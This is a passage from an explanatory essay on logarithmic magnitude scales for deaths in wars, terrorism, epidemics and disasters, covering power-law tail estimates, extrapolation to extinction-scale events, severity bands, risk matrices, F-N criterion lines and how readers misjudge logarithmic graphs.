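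It is less clear whether this was a single event. The database that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch used defines an attack as one target in one city on one day. Under this rule, 11 September is three attacks, in New York, Washington and Shanksville, Pennsylvania. Splitting it hardly affects the magnitude, because most of the victims died in New York and including the others only raises it to 3.47. On 7 October, the attackers struck more than 20 communities, several army bases and a music festival. If each site counts separately, the day becomes dozens of attacks. The largest, at the festival, killed more than 360 people and has a magnitude of about 2.6.

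Schoenberg had warned that deciding where one terrorist event ends and another begins, and whether an event is terrorism or a battle, is often subjective. Both problems apply to 7 October, when about a third of the dead were soldiers, police or other security personnel. Counting it as one attack makes more sense for estimating how many people one planned operation can kill. But anyone comparing it with a curve fitted to separate sites should split it by site too, even though the resulting entries are not independent.

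Gill questioned whether deaths measure the size of a terrorist attack, since its purpose is to frighten people. In May 2013, two men murdered an off-duty soldier in London (magnitude 0), and a series of attacks in Iraq killed 449 people in total (magnitude 2.65), yet far more people in Western countries heard about the murder. This is a fair objection to using the scale to measure political impact, but not to using it to measure deaths.

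### Why wars and single attacks have different exponents

Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, fitted power laws to the individual events within 273 conflicts from 1989 to 2016. The exponents averaged 2.5, and 95% of them fell between 1.6 and 4.0. The exponents for 60 terrorist organisations also clustered around 2.5. Whole wars have lower exponents, between about 1.5 and 1.7. One reason may be that a war is a sum of many separate attacks and battles.

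Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, used a simulation to derive the exponents for whole wars from the exponents for events within wars. They gave each of 1,000 simulated wars its own event exponent, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For each war, they drew a random number of events, gave each event a random size, and added up the deaths. When they fitted power laws to samples of 100 wars, the exponents for whole wars mostly fell between 1.5 and 1.7.

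Variation between wars explains most of the flattening in the curve for wars as a whole. A war with 1,000 events, an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum of one death per event averages three deaths per event, or about 3,000 in total. If the exponent is 1.6 instead, one event in 1,000 kills at least 100,000 people, so a single event can kill more people than the entire first war. A few wars combine a low exponent with many events, and their enormous totals flatten the curve.

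This shows that the two sets of exponents are compatible, but the result depends on how much the event exponents really vary. Some of the observed spread must be estimation error, because some of the power laws were fitted to as few as 30 events. If the true spread is narrower, fewer wars would have very low exponents, and more of the flattening would have to come from differences in the number of events.

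*Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* proposes an explanation for why event exponents should centre on 2.5: fighters continually join into larger groups, which then break up. In the basic model, group sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and if each group kills in proportion to its size, death tolls follow the same law. Clauset and colleagues were sceptical of a universal value because the exponents they had found differed so much between weapons and between countries. Later versions of the theory allow exponents from 1.5 to 3.5, depending on how well large groups hold together. This range fits more of the data but makes the theory harder to refute.

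Abdou and Johnson (2026) ran the latest test in *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, estimating exponents for nine periods between 2023 and 2025. Nearly all the exponents were between 2.5 and 3.5, but only one of the nine fits had a p-value above 0.1, and the researchers acknowledge that the data are poor. The data came from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, which Spagat, van Weezel, Johnson and colleagues had criticised in 2019 for entering ten deaths whenever the true number was unknown. This practice produced a large artificial spike at exactly ten deaths in the project's figures for Yemen from 2015 to 2019.

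## Extrapolating towards the size of the world population

The deadliest war on record, the Second World War, has a magnitude of about 7.9 counting civilians. The scale ends at 9.92, the magnitude of a war that kills all 8.3 billion people alive. Such a war would be about 114 times as deadly as the Second World War. No war has reached the two magnitudes in between, so any estimate for that range has to come from extending a curve fitted to smaller wars or from reasoning about how so many people could die.

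Hayes ended his 2002 American Scientist article by warning that humanity had the power to fight a war of magnitude 8 or 9, and added, "After a war of magnitude 9.8, no one would say anything at all." Magnitude 9.8 is 6.3 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive at the time. The same number of deaths today would leave about two billion survivors, but the magnitude of a war that killed everyone has risen by only about 0.12.

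### Why a low exponent gives an infinite mean

The mean death toll of a power law is the sum of every possible toll multiplied by its probability. Counting only events between the cutoff x_min and some maximum M, that sum is

((α − 1) / (2 − α)) × x_min × ((M / x_min)^(2 − α) − 1)

If α is above 2, the power 2 − α is negative, so the term containing M shrinks towards zero as M rises, and the sum approaches a fixed value. If α is below 2, the term grows without limit. The table shows the sum for a cutoff of 1,000 deaths.

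| Largest toll included | Sum, α = 1.5 | Sum, α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 99,000 | 2,970 |
| 1 billion | 999,000 | 2,997 |
| 100 billion | 9,999,000 | 3,000 |

With an exponent of 2.5, typical of terrorist attacks, events above ten million deaths add almost nothing to the mean death toll. With an exponent of 1.5, close to that for interstate wars, the mean grows tenfold each time the maximum M rises by two, so it is infinite if M has no upper limit.

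The last row is impossible because the world has far fewer than 100 billion people. Cirillo and Taleb point out that if the mean were infinite, war would eventually drive humanity extinct. Stopping the sum at the world population of 8.3 billion gives a mean of about 2.9 million deaths for an exponent of 1.5. But half of that mean comes from wars that kill more than a quarter of humanity, which no war has ever done.

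This also makes averages calculated from real wars unreliable. Clauset imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would measure many tiny people in a row, then a giant who changed the average completely.

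### Cirillo and Taleb's transformation

Cirillo and Taleb wanted to use statistical tools designed for quantities without an upper limit, but war deaths have one. Their solution was to stretch the data so that the ceiling moves to infinity, fit a curve to the stretched data, and then convert the results back. They started with their 565 conflicts of more than 3,000 deaths and scaled each toll up to the world population of 2015, which was 7.2 billion. They then transformed each scaled toll Y with the formula

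φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y) / (H − L))

L is the smallest toll under study, H is the ceiling, and the logarithm is natural. When L is tiny compared with H, it almost cancels out, so the formula is very nearly H × log(H / survivors). The next table uses the formula with H at today's ceiling of 8.3 billion and L at 145,000.

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths | Transformed value | Change in magnitude |
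|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 million | 83.4 million | 7.92 to 7.92 |
| 19% | 1.58 billion | 1.75 billion | 9.20 to 9.24 |
| 90% | 7.47 billion | 19.1 billion | 9.87 to 10.28 |
| 99% | 8.22 billion | 38.2 billion | 9.91 to 10.58 |

The transformation barely changes a loss of 1% of the world population. It increases the largest share in Cirillo and Taleb's data, 19% in China's Three Kingdoms period, by only about a tenth. The effect is much larger near 100%. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 0.04 to the real magnitude but doubles the transformed value, which would be infinite if everyone died.

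Next, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed tolls above 145,000, which they treat as comparable to 25,000 deaths in the unscaled data. They report a tail parameter ξ (xi) of 1.59. The exponent α is 1 + 1/ξ, or 1.63, well below 2. The fit passed a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.37. The scaled tolls gave practically the same ξ before the transformation, as expected, because no war in the data comes close to the ceiling.

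To return to real deaths, they reversed the transformation:

Y = H − (H − L) × e^((L − Z) / H)

where Z is the transformed value. The fitted curve has no upper limit, so it allows a Z of 83 billion. With a ceiling of 8.3 billion, that converts to a war that leaves about 377,000 people alive. No value of Z, however large, converts to more deaths than there are people, so the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb call it the shadow mean, because it isn't visible in the data. In terms of α, their formula is

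shadow mean = L + (H − L) × e^c × c^(α − 1) × Γ(2 − α, c)

where c is (α − 1)σ / H, σ (sigma) is the fitted scale of the distribution, and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral that software can evaluate.

For wars above 145,000 scaled deaths, they give a shadow mean of 36.9 million, about twice the 17.7 million average of the recorded tolls. The ratio varies with other thresholds and with unscaled data, but they put it at 1.5 or more in every case. Substituting their published parameters into the formula gives only about 30 million, or 1.7 times the recorded average, so the direction of the result is more certain than the exact figure. The choice of ceiling matters little, since raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increases their shadow mean by only 9%.

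The argument for a shadow mean is sound, because a sample from such a distribution usually misses the rarest and largest events, so its average is usually too low. But the size of the correction depends on wars that nobody has observed. With the published parameters, nearly two-thirds of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill more than 19% of humanity.

The choice of transformation determines much of the estimated probability of tolls near the size of the world population. Any smooth function that leaves small tolls unchanged and sends the maximum to infinity would fit the record about equally well. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves of influenza pandemics*, a study of influenza deaths, instead uses a bounded Pareto distribution, a power law that stops at a maximum. If the exponent stays at 1.63, Cirillo and Taleb's transformation implies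 that 22% of wars that kill at least 19% of humanity would kill at least 90%, and 14% would kill at least 99%. A bounded Pareto with the same maximum gives about 4% and 0.3%. Historical data can't settle which is closer to the truth, so the method gives a finite mean but no reliable odds of near-total loss.

### A war with a billion battle deaths

Clauset forecasts a 43% chance per century of a war as large as the Second World War, or about one every 161 years on average. That forecast stays within the range of the data, but in his 2018 article in Science Advances, he also extended the same model to a war with a billion battle deaths (magnitude 9). The median waiting time for such a war is 1,339 years, and 90% of the simulated waits fall between 383 and 11,489 years. Bardi (2019) reprints the passage in *What are the chances of a war*.

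A short calculation gives a result close to that median. With an exponent of 1.53 and a cutoff of 7,061 deaths, about one in 540 wars above the cutoff would kill at least a billion people. Wars above the cutoff have started about every 3.5 years, so a billion-death war would occur about once every 1,900 years on average, or with roughly a 5% chance per century. The median wait would be about 1,300 years. Changing the exponent by its standard error, to 1.46 or 1.60, changes the average wait to about 830 or 4,400 years.

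Clauset wrote that this forecast needs "an even stronger assumption of stationarity" than the 100-year forecast. The rules that generate wars would have to stay the same for over a thousand years, although his data cover only 181. Spagat and van Weezel, who found evidence of a decline in war, would dispute that assumption.

A billion deaths would be about 12% of the present population, although Bardi describes it as the extermination of most of humankind. Clauset's own description, a global catastrophe that would probably end modern civilisation, is more defensible. The model also sets no upper limit on deaths. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.53, about a third of the wars that kill at least a billion people would kill more than 8.3 billion, the present world population. This doesn't affect the waiting time for a war that kills a billion or more, but it shows that the model allows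 physically impossible death tolls.

A bigger problem is that the Correlates of War figures exclude civilians, so the forecast is literally for about a billion dead soldiers, far more than have ever served at once. Clauset thought a war this large was possible if states used nuclear weapons widely, but most of the victims would then be civilians. The extrapolation uses a curve fitted to soldiers' deaths to predict mostly civilian deaths. For the Second World War, including civilians raises the death toll by a factor of more than four.

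*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates how often a war would kill more than five billion people. The paper uses an exponent of 1.41 and calculates the share of wars that large as (5 billion)^(−0.41), or about 0.0001. If a new war starts every two years, that means one such war every 20,000 years or so. The paper assumes that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of these wars and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk from biological warfare of about one in two million.

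Their formula starts the power law at a single death, but lists of wars usually include only those with at least 1,000. Starting it at 1,000 raises the estimated frequency of wars with more than five billion deaths 17-fold, to about one every 1,100 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the method "naive" and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They use it to compare the value of different precautions, which requires much less accuracy than a forecast.

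### Epidemics

The deadliest epidemic on record killed about 150 million people, which puts it at magnitude 8.2, a little higher than the deadliest war. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the same transformation to 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few enormous epidemics dominate the total. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they found an exponent of 1.62 and a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with an ordinary average of 13.9 million.

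That exponent is very uncertain because only about 25 epidemics were above the threshold. The estimate of ξ is only about 1.2 standard errors from the value at which the mean stops being infinite. The case for an infinite mean also relied on a graph of the largest epidemic's share of all deaths. If the mean is finite, this share should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but it didn't.

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) replies that the share can shrink very slowly even when the mean is finite. It shows that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits all 72 epidemics well, with a p-value of 0.95. A power law also fits the epidemics above 33,000 deaths, with a p-value of 0.21. The two curves are very close over most of the data but diverge at the highest death tolls. With the published parameters, an epidemic with at least a billion deaths is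 about seven times as likely under the power law as under the lognormal.

Another way to deal with the ceiling is to measure an epidemic's intensity instead of its total deaths. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) divides each epidemic's deaths by the world population and by the epidemic's duration. This intensity has no fixed maximum, because the same number of deaths could always occur in a shorter time. Using 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, the paper reports a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.71. It estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now recurs about once every 879 years.

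A correction more than doubled the wait, which the article first gave as 400 years. An earlier conference abstract by the same researchers put the average interval between pandemics that kill most of humanity at less than 12,000 years. That figure predates the correction and is probably too low. Measuring intensity also does not solve the problem of the ceiling for total deaths, because a mild epidemic that lasts for decades can kill as many people as a short, severe one.

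Human survival provides a separate check at the very top of the scale. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 87,000. This limit applies only to extinction, not to epidemics that kill most people and spare some. It is also weaker evidence about modern pandemics, because disease now spreads between continents faster than it could have spread between the scattered groups of early humans.

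### Does the line continue to magnitude 9?

One argument for extending the war curve is that Clauset's power law fits from magnitude 3.85 to 7.22, and a billion deaths is less than two magnitudes further. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* found no tendency for interstate wars to de-escalate as they grow, which is a possible reason for the curve to continue. But the paper's data include no war as large as the Second World War.

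Technology may also have removed a limit on how many people a war can kill. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a modern conflict could spread everywhere and its weapons could kill everyone. If 19th-century armies lacked the means to kill a billion people, a curve fitted partly to their wars could underestimate the risk of such a war today.

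Other limits could bend the line down. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that governments can manage only so many alliances and fronts at once. However, their top group contained only 13 wars, and public pressure would have little time to work in a nuclear war that lasted hours.

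Geography limits death tolls more strongly as they approach the world population. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Regional populations have come much closer to total loss than the world population has. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Western Abenaki of North America, who lost 98% of their population after exposure to European diseases, but this doesn't show that a single disease could do the same on every continent.

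We can't tell from the existing data which way the line bends. If the exponent rose from 1.53 to 2 above the size of the Second World War, a war with a billion battle deaths would be about seven times rarer, but the line would fit every recorded war just as well. The line might even rise, because nuclear deterrence could prevent most wars between great powers while making the few that occur far deadlier. Wars of magnitude 8.5 could then be more common than wars of magnitude 7.5. Reich and Porter's objection about thunderstorms and tropical storms is stronger here than it was for terrorism, because nuclear war may be a different process from the wars in the data.

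Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction through war differ enormously for this reason. Replying to an online essay, *Can a war cause human extinction*, the researcher Stephen Clare accepted that his own power-law estimates had been too high and that other models would imply much lower chances. But he found the essay's preferred estimate "so infinitesimally small that something must be going wrong". Both reactions are reasonable. The fitted curve gives good reason not to dismiss a war of magnitude 9 as impossible, but a useful probability would have to come mainly from evidence about arsenals, their likely targets and the survivors' access to food.

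## Grouping deaths into severity bands and how readers take them

Emergency planners and safety regulators usually sort events into severity bands and rarely work with fitted curves. Each band is a labelled class that covers a range of death tolls. Richardson similarly grouped his wars by the nearest whole magnitude. Later scales gave the groups names and colours, and many users see only those.

### Two scales built on powers of ten

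The Bradford Disaster Scale uses Richardson's formula, which Keller and Wilson credit to him in *An Evaluation of Chemically Related Disasters Using the Bradford Disaster Scale*. They define a disaster as an event that kills at least ten people over a relatively short period, and they divide the scale into classes at each whole magnitude.

The Hillsborough stadium crush, with 95 deaths in the list, has magnitude 1.98 and belongs to class 1. The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, with 166 deaths, has magnitude 2.22 and belongs to class 2. The list gives 2,000 deaths and a magnitude of 3.00 for the Bhopal gas leak. The correct magnitude for 2,000 deaths is 3.30, but the leak belongs to class 3 either way.

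Unlike Richardson's classes, the Bradford ones round down, so a war of magnitude 5.7 belongs to class 5 instead of class 6.

Caldera and Wirasinghe (2021), in *A universal severity classification for natural disasters*, use the same cut-offs but number the levels from 0 to 10 and name them. They object to people using "catastrophe" for both Hurricane Mitch, which killed 11,000, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000. In their scheme, the hurricane is a "calamity" and only the tsunami is a "catastrophe". They wanted to call the top level "apocalypse" but dropped the word because of its religious connotation.

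| Deaths | Magnitude | Bradford class | Universal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0 to 0.95 | 0 | 1, Emergency |
| 10 to 99 | 1 to just under 2 | 1 | 2, Disaster type 1 |
| 100 to 999 | 2 to just under 3 | 2 | 3, Disaster type 2 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 3 to just under 4 | 3 | 4, Calamity type 1 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 4 to just under 5 | 4 | 5, Calamity type 2 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | 5 to just under 6 | 5 | 6, Catastrophe type 1 |
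| 1 million to just under 10 million | 6 to just under 7 | 6 | 7, Catastrophe type 2 |
| 10 million to just under 100 million | 7 to just under 8 | None | 8, Cataclysm type 1 |
| 100 million to just under 1 billion | 8 to just under 9 | None | 9, Cataclysm type 2 |
| 1 billion or more | 9 to 9.92 | None | 10, Partial or full extinction |

Level 0 means no impact, but ranking disasters by deaths also puts those that only injured people or destroyed homes at level 0. Caldera and Wirasinghe chose deaths as the first measure because death is final, easy to define, and correlated with other kinds of loss. The correlation can fail badly in individual cases. Floods in southern Alberta in 2013 killed four people and cost $5.7 billion, while the 2004 tsunami killed more than 35,000 people in Sri Lanka and cost $1.32 billion there. The flood is level 1 and the tsunami level 5 by deaths, but both are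 level 7 on the paper's parallel scale for damage.

Later work on both scales also covers losses other than deaths. Keller, Meniconi and colleagues (1997), in *Analysis of fatality, injury, evacuation and cost data*, calculated separate magnitudes for injuries, evacuations and damage. The dissertation *Innovative Universal Severity Classification System for Natural Disasters* instead combines several kinds of loss into one measure. A combined measure can rank a flood that killed nobody, but it requires deciding how many ruined homes count as much as one death.

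Another weakness of the Universal scheme is that its estimated probabilities for levels 7 to 10 are extrapolations, because the largest toll in its data is 300,000. One fitted curve put two in every 10,000 severe disasters at level 10, and another put three in every 100 million there, a nearly 7,000-fold difference. Caldera and Wirasinghe preferred the second because it matched the higher recorded levels better, but there are no data above level 6 to test it against.

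### The bands in the UK's risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* scores the worst plausible version of each risk from 1 to 5. Its bands for deaths are narrower than the Bradford classes, since the upper limit of each closed band is about five times that of the band before.

| Score | Label | Deaths | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1 to 8 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 2 | Limited | 9 to 40 | 0.95 to 1.60 |
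| 3 | Moderate | 41 to 200 | 1.61 to 2.30 |
| 4 | Significant | 201 to 1,000 | 2.30 to 3.00 |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Above 3.00 |

The UK government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* kept these figures. In the 2026 edition, a "moderate" risk still means up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

"Catastrophic" starts at 1,001 deaths in the UK scheme and at 100,000 in the Universal scheme, two magnitudes higher. The UK's top band also has no upper limit. It runs from 1,001 deaths to the whole UK population of about 69 million, which is nearly five magnitudes, while the four lower bands together cover three. An accident that kills 2,000 people and a pandemic that kills 200,000 therefore fall in the same band. That may suit a government deciding whether to prepare a national response, because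 it would need one for either event, but it doesn't help readers compare the two.

Readers also cannot infer a death toll from a risk's overall score, because deaths are only one part of it. The score covers seven kinds of impact, including economic damage and disruption to essential services. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the rating for water supply failure rose to "catastrophic" because further analysis predicted much worse effects on essential services.

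### What the bands lose

Disasters that kill 10 and 90 people fall into the same Bradford class, although the second is nine times as deadly, while disasters that kill 99 and 100 people fall into different classes. The magnitudes for 10, 90, 99 and 100 deaths are 1.00, 1.95, 1.996 and 2.00, which keep the first two disasters well apart and the last two close together. The information is therefore lost by grouping disasters into bands, not by taking logarithms.

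Adding up banded events makes the loss of precision worse. Keller and Wilson count 901 class 1 disasters in Europe between 1888 and 1988. A reader who knows only their class can tell that they killed between 9,010 and 89,199 people in total. The single class 5 disaster on the same list killed at least 100,000, more than all 901 together, but it would be almost invisible on a chart of the number of disasters in each class.

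Bands of unequal width can also distort how quickly frequency seems to fall with size. Keller and Wilson list 93 chemical disasters worldwide from 1970 to 1987 in class 0, 75 in class 1, five in class 2 and one, Bhopal, in class 3. Their data for class 0 start at five deaths and so cover only 0.3 of a magnitude, which makes the number of events seem to barely fall between classes 0 and 1. At the same density, a full magnitude would hold about 310 events, roughly four times as many as class 1.

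Richardson's margin of error, a factor of three either way, covers almost a whole magnitude. The UK bands for scores 2 to 4 are only about 0.7 of a magnitude wide, so the range of possible tolls around any estimate there always crosses at least one boundary. There is a reasonable case for bands when the data are rough, since a precise figure would then mean little, but reporting a magnitude with its uncertainty, such as 2.3 ± 0.5, avoids having to choose between bands.

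Bands are more useful when each one corresponds to a decision. Keller and Wilson suggested that emergency planners prepare mainly for man-made disasters with 20 to 50 deaths and up to 100 severely injured survivors. A hospital can use that range to estimate how many beds and staff it would need.

### When a risk matrix ranks the smaller risk higher

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes axes that typically have three to eight bands each. A risk's rating depends only on its cell, so the matrix loses information about differences in likelihood and severity within each band.

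In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that grouping severity into bands can produce rankings that are wrong as well as coarse. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two fuel leaks, rated by a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but the small spills count as negligible in severity, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Five ounces an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, so the "medium" leak spills more than five times as much fuel as the "high" one.

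The UK bands can likewise rank one risk above another that has more expected deaths. Suppose one risk has a 24% chance of killing 190 people and another has a 6% chance of killing 210. Both fall in the 5–25% likelihood band. If deaths alone set the impact score, the first scores 3 and the second scores 4, so the second ranks higher. But the expected number of deaths, the probability multiplied by the toll, is 45.6 for the first and 12.6 for the second.

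Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when severe events are also the unlikely ones. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, are divided at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk medium if one value is above 0.5 and low if both are below it. A risk with values of 0.6 and 0.15 is therefore rated medium, although their product, which measures the size of the risk, is only 0.09. A risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35 is rated low, although its product is 0.14. Every low risk in this example is at least as large as every medium one, so a manager who followed the ratings would always deal with the smaller risks first. Larger wars, attacks and disasters are generally rarer too, though the pattern is seldom this neat.

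Careful design limits how badly a risk matrix can misrank risks. If both axes have fivefold bands, two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of up to 25, but a risk can exceed one in the next cell up by a factor of only about five. These limits don't apply to open-ended top bands. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of 30 papers that used matrices and recommended them as best practice. It lists "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating, among the method's known flaws. A matrix is fine for starting a discussion about which risks to study, but it is a poor basis for dividing a budget when analysts can estimate the probabilities and death tolls directly.

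### Frequency-fatality curves

Regulators of dams and chemical plants often use a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, instead. For each number of deaths N, it shows F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. It is an exceedance curve on logarithmic axes, so it needs no severity bands. The regulator draws a criterion line on the graph, and a plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point.

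The slope of the line determines how much rarer larger accidents must be. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer with a slope of −1, and a hundred times rarer with a slope of −2.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats a chance of more than one in 5,000 a year of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable. Analysts often plot that limit on a graph of frequency against deaths, with both axes logarithmic, and draw a line with a slope of −1 through it. The traditional Dutch guideline for hazardous sites has a slope of −2.

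| Deaths, at least | Limit on a slope of −1 through the British point | Dutch guideline, slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 billion years |

The Dutch line starts at ten deaths, where it is 100 times stricter, and is 10,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths. Nobody can confirm from accident records that a plant meets a limit of once in a billion years, so compliance depends entirely on the engineers' model. The Australian guidelines for existing dams deal with this problem by levelling off the limit. It falls with a slope of −1 from one in 1,000 a year for a single death to one in 100,000 for 100 deaths, then stays there for any higher death toll.

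A line with a slope of −1 corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 2, which gives equal expected deaths at every magnitude. A slope of −2 corresponds to an exponent of 3, so each magnitude adds a tenth as many expected deaths as the one below. The frequency of terrorist attacks, with an exponent of about 2.4, falls more steeply than the first line but less steeply than the second. Wars between states, with an exponent of about 1.5, would eventually cross either line, however rare small wars were, unless something capped the death toll.

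Evans and Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that these lines can lead to inconsistent decisions, because a plant can fail on a single point of its curve regardless of the rest. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant would kill 100 people and is expected once in 9,000 years. The plant fails the British line at N = 100, with about 0.011 expected deaths a year. A second plant can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, but its curve stays just below the line. It passes, with about 0.075 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many.

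The result also depends on what counts as one plant. If a company splits a site that fails into two legal entities, each entity may pass even though the neighbours face the same danger.

### Is each step equally bad?

The choice between slopes raises the question of how much worse a larger event is, which the magnitude scale does not settle. If every death counts the same, an event that kills 1,000 people is ten times as bad as one that kills 100. If badness rises with the square of the toll, which fits a slope of −2, it is 100 times as bad. If the magnitude itself measured badness, it would be 1.5 times as bad, since the magnitudes are 3 and 2.

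The last option is very hard to defend. It would make nine additional deaths, when the toll rises from one to ten, as bad as nine million additional deaths, when it rises from one million to ten million.

The argument for counting every death the same is that a person who dies in a large accident loses as much as a person who dies alone. A regulator with a fixed budget who follows this rule will prevent as many deaths as possible, so giving extra weight to large accidents means accepting more deaths overall. Under the squared rule, which weights each accident by the square of its death toll, preventing one accident that kills 100 people would be worth more than preventing 9,999 accidents that kill one person each.

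But large events can do harm that the death toll misses. They can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out a whole community, or destroy the institutions that would have helped the survivors. Some of this harm is a reason to count indirect deaths rather than to give each death more weight. If 50 patients die because a disaster has filled the hospital, adding them to the toll is simpler than squaring the toll to give large events more weight. The loss of a community or a government is harder to express in deaths, so the case for extra weight is stronger there.

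Another argument is that a large accident destroys public trust. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff replied in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that the number of deaths is a poor predictor of lost trust, because people react to what an accident seems to reveal about future danger. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant set back the whole American nuclear industry, but it caused no immediate deaths, so a formula based only on deaths would have given it no weight.

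It is also unclear whether the public wants large accidents to get extra weight. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, asked people to compare safety on the London Underground with safety on the roads. They found that people valued safety on the Underground about 50% more highly, but found no significant premium for preventing large accidents.

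The UK register may implicitly give large death tolls extra weight. Its bands for deaths rise about fivefold at each step, but its bands for economic cost rise tenfold, from millions of pounds for a score of 1 to tens of billions for a score of 5. One death, the bottom of the lowest band, therefore gets the same score as £1 million, while 1,001 deaths, the bottom of the highest, get the same score as £10 billion, or about £10 million per death. The UK government presents these figures as example indicators rather than as a price for a life, so the pattern may simply result from choosing round numbers.

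For most accidents, it seems better to count all deaths equally and list other losses separately, because readers can then see the trade-offs between deaths and other losses. This works less well near the top of the scale, where the other losses may include the collapse of society.

### How people read logarithmic graphs

Even readers who accept that each step means ten times as many deaths may not see that increase on a graph. Romano, Sotis and colleagues tested this in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (2020). They showed 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths, with either a linear or a logarithmic scale chosen at random, and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. About 84% of those with the linear graph answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The groups also differed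 in how worried they were and which policies they supported.

Readers of a logarithmic graph can easily mistake slower percentage growth for fewer deaths. If total deaths rise from 4,000 to 12,000 in one week and to 24,000 in the next, the second week has more deaths, 12,000 against 8,000. But the line climbs 0.48 in the first week and only 0.30 in the second, so the deadlier week looks milder. The smaller climb correctly shows that total deaths grew by a smaller percentage in the second week.

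*Graphs with Logarithmic Axes Distort Lay Judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) reports similar problems. People who saw logarithmic graphs of COVID-19 cases predicted case growth less accurately, thought the disease less dangerous and were less willing to support measures against it. Teaching people how the axis worked reduced these effects but didn't remove them.

A Canadian survey experiment, by contrast, found that showing people a logarithmic rather than a linear graph did not affect their support for lockdowns (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*). This is consistent with the finding that people misread the graphs, because someone can misread a graph and still hold the same opinion about lockdowns. There is therefore much better evidence that logarithmic axes confuse general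 readers than that they change which policies people support. All three experiments used graphs of one growing epidemic, and a list of separate events with their magnitudes may be easier or harder to read.

People also have trouble judging large numbers that aren't presented on a logarithmic scale. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997), participants judged aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. They valued it more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

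In another of their experiments, participants decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Some participants may have expected an institute working on a larger problem to achieve more for the money, in which case their answers reflected how they judged the institute's performance rather than how they valued a life. But that explanation fits the refugee camp experiment less well.

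A magnitude scale has a stronger version of the same effect. Saving 9,000 of 15,000 people lowers the magnitude of the loss from 4.18 to 3.78, a drop of 0.40, while saving 9,000 of 290,000 lowers it only from 5.46 to 5.45. To lower it by 0.40 in the larger group, the institute would have to save 174,000 people, well above the 100,000 that the median participant required.

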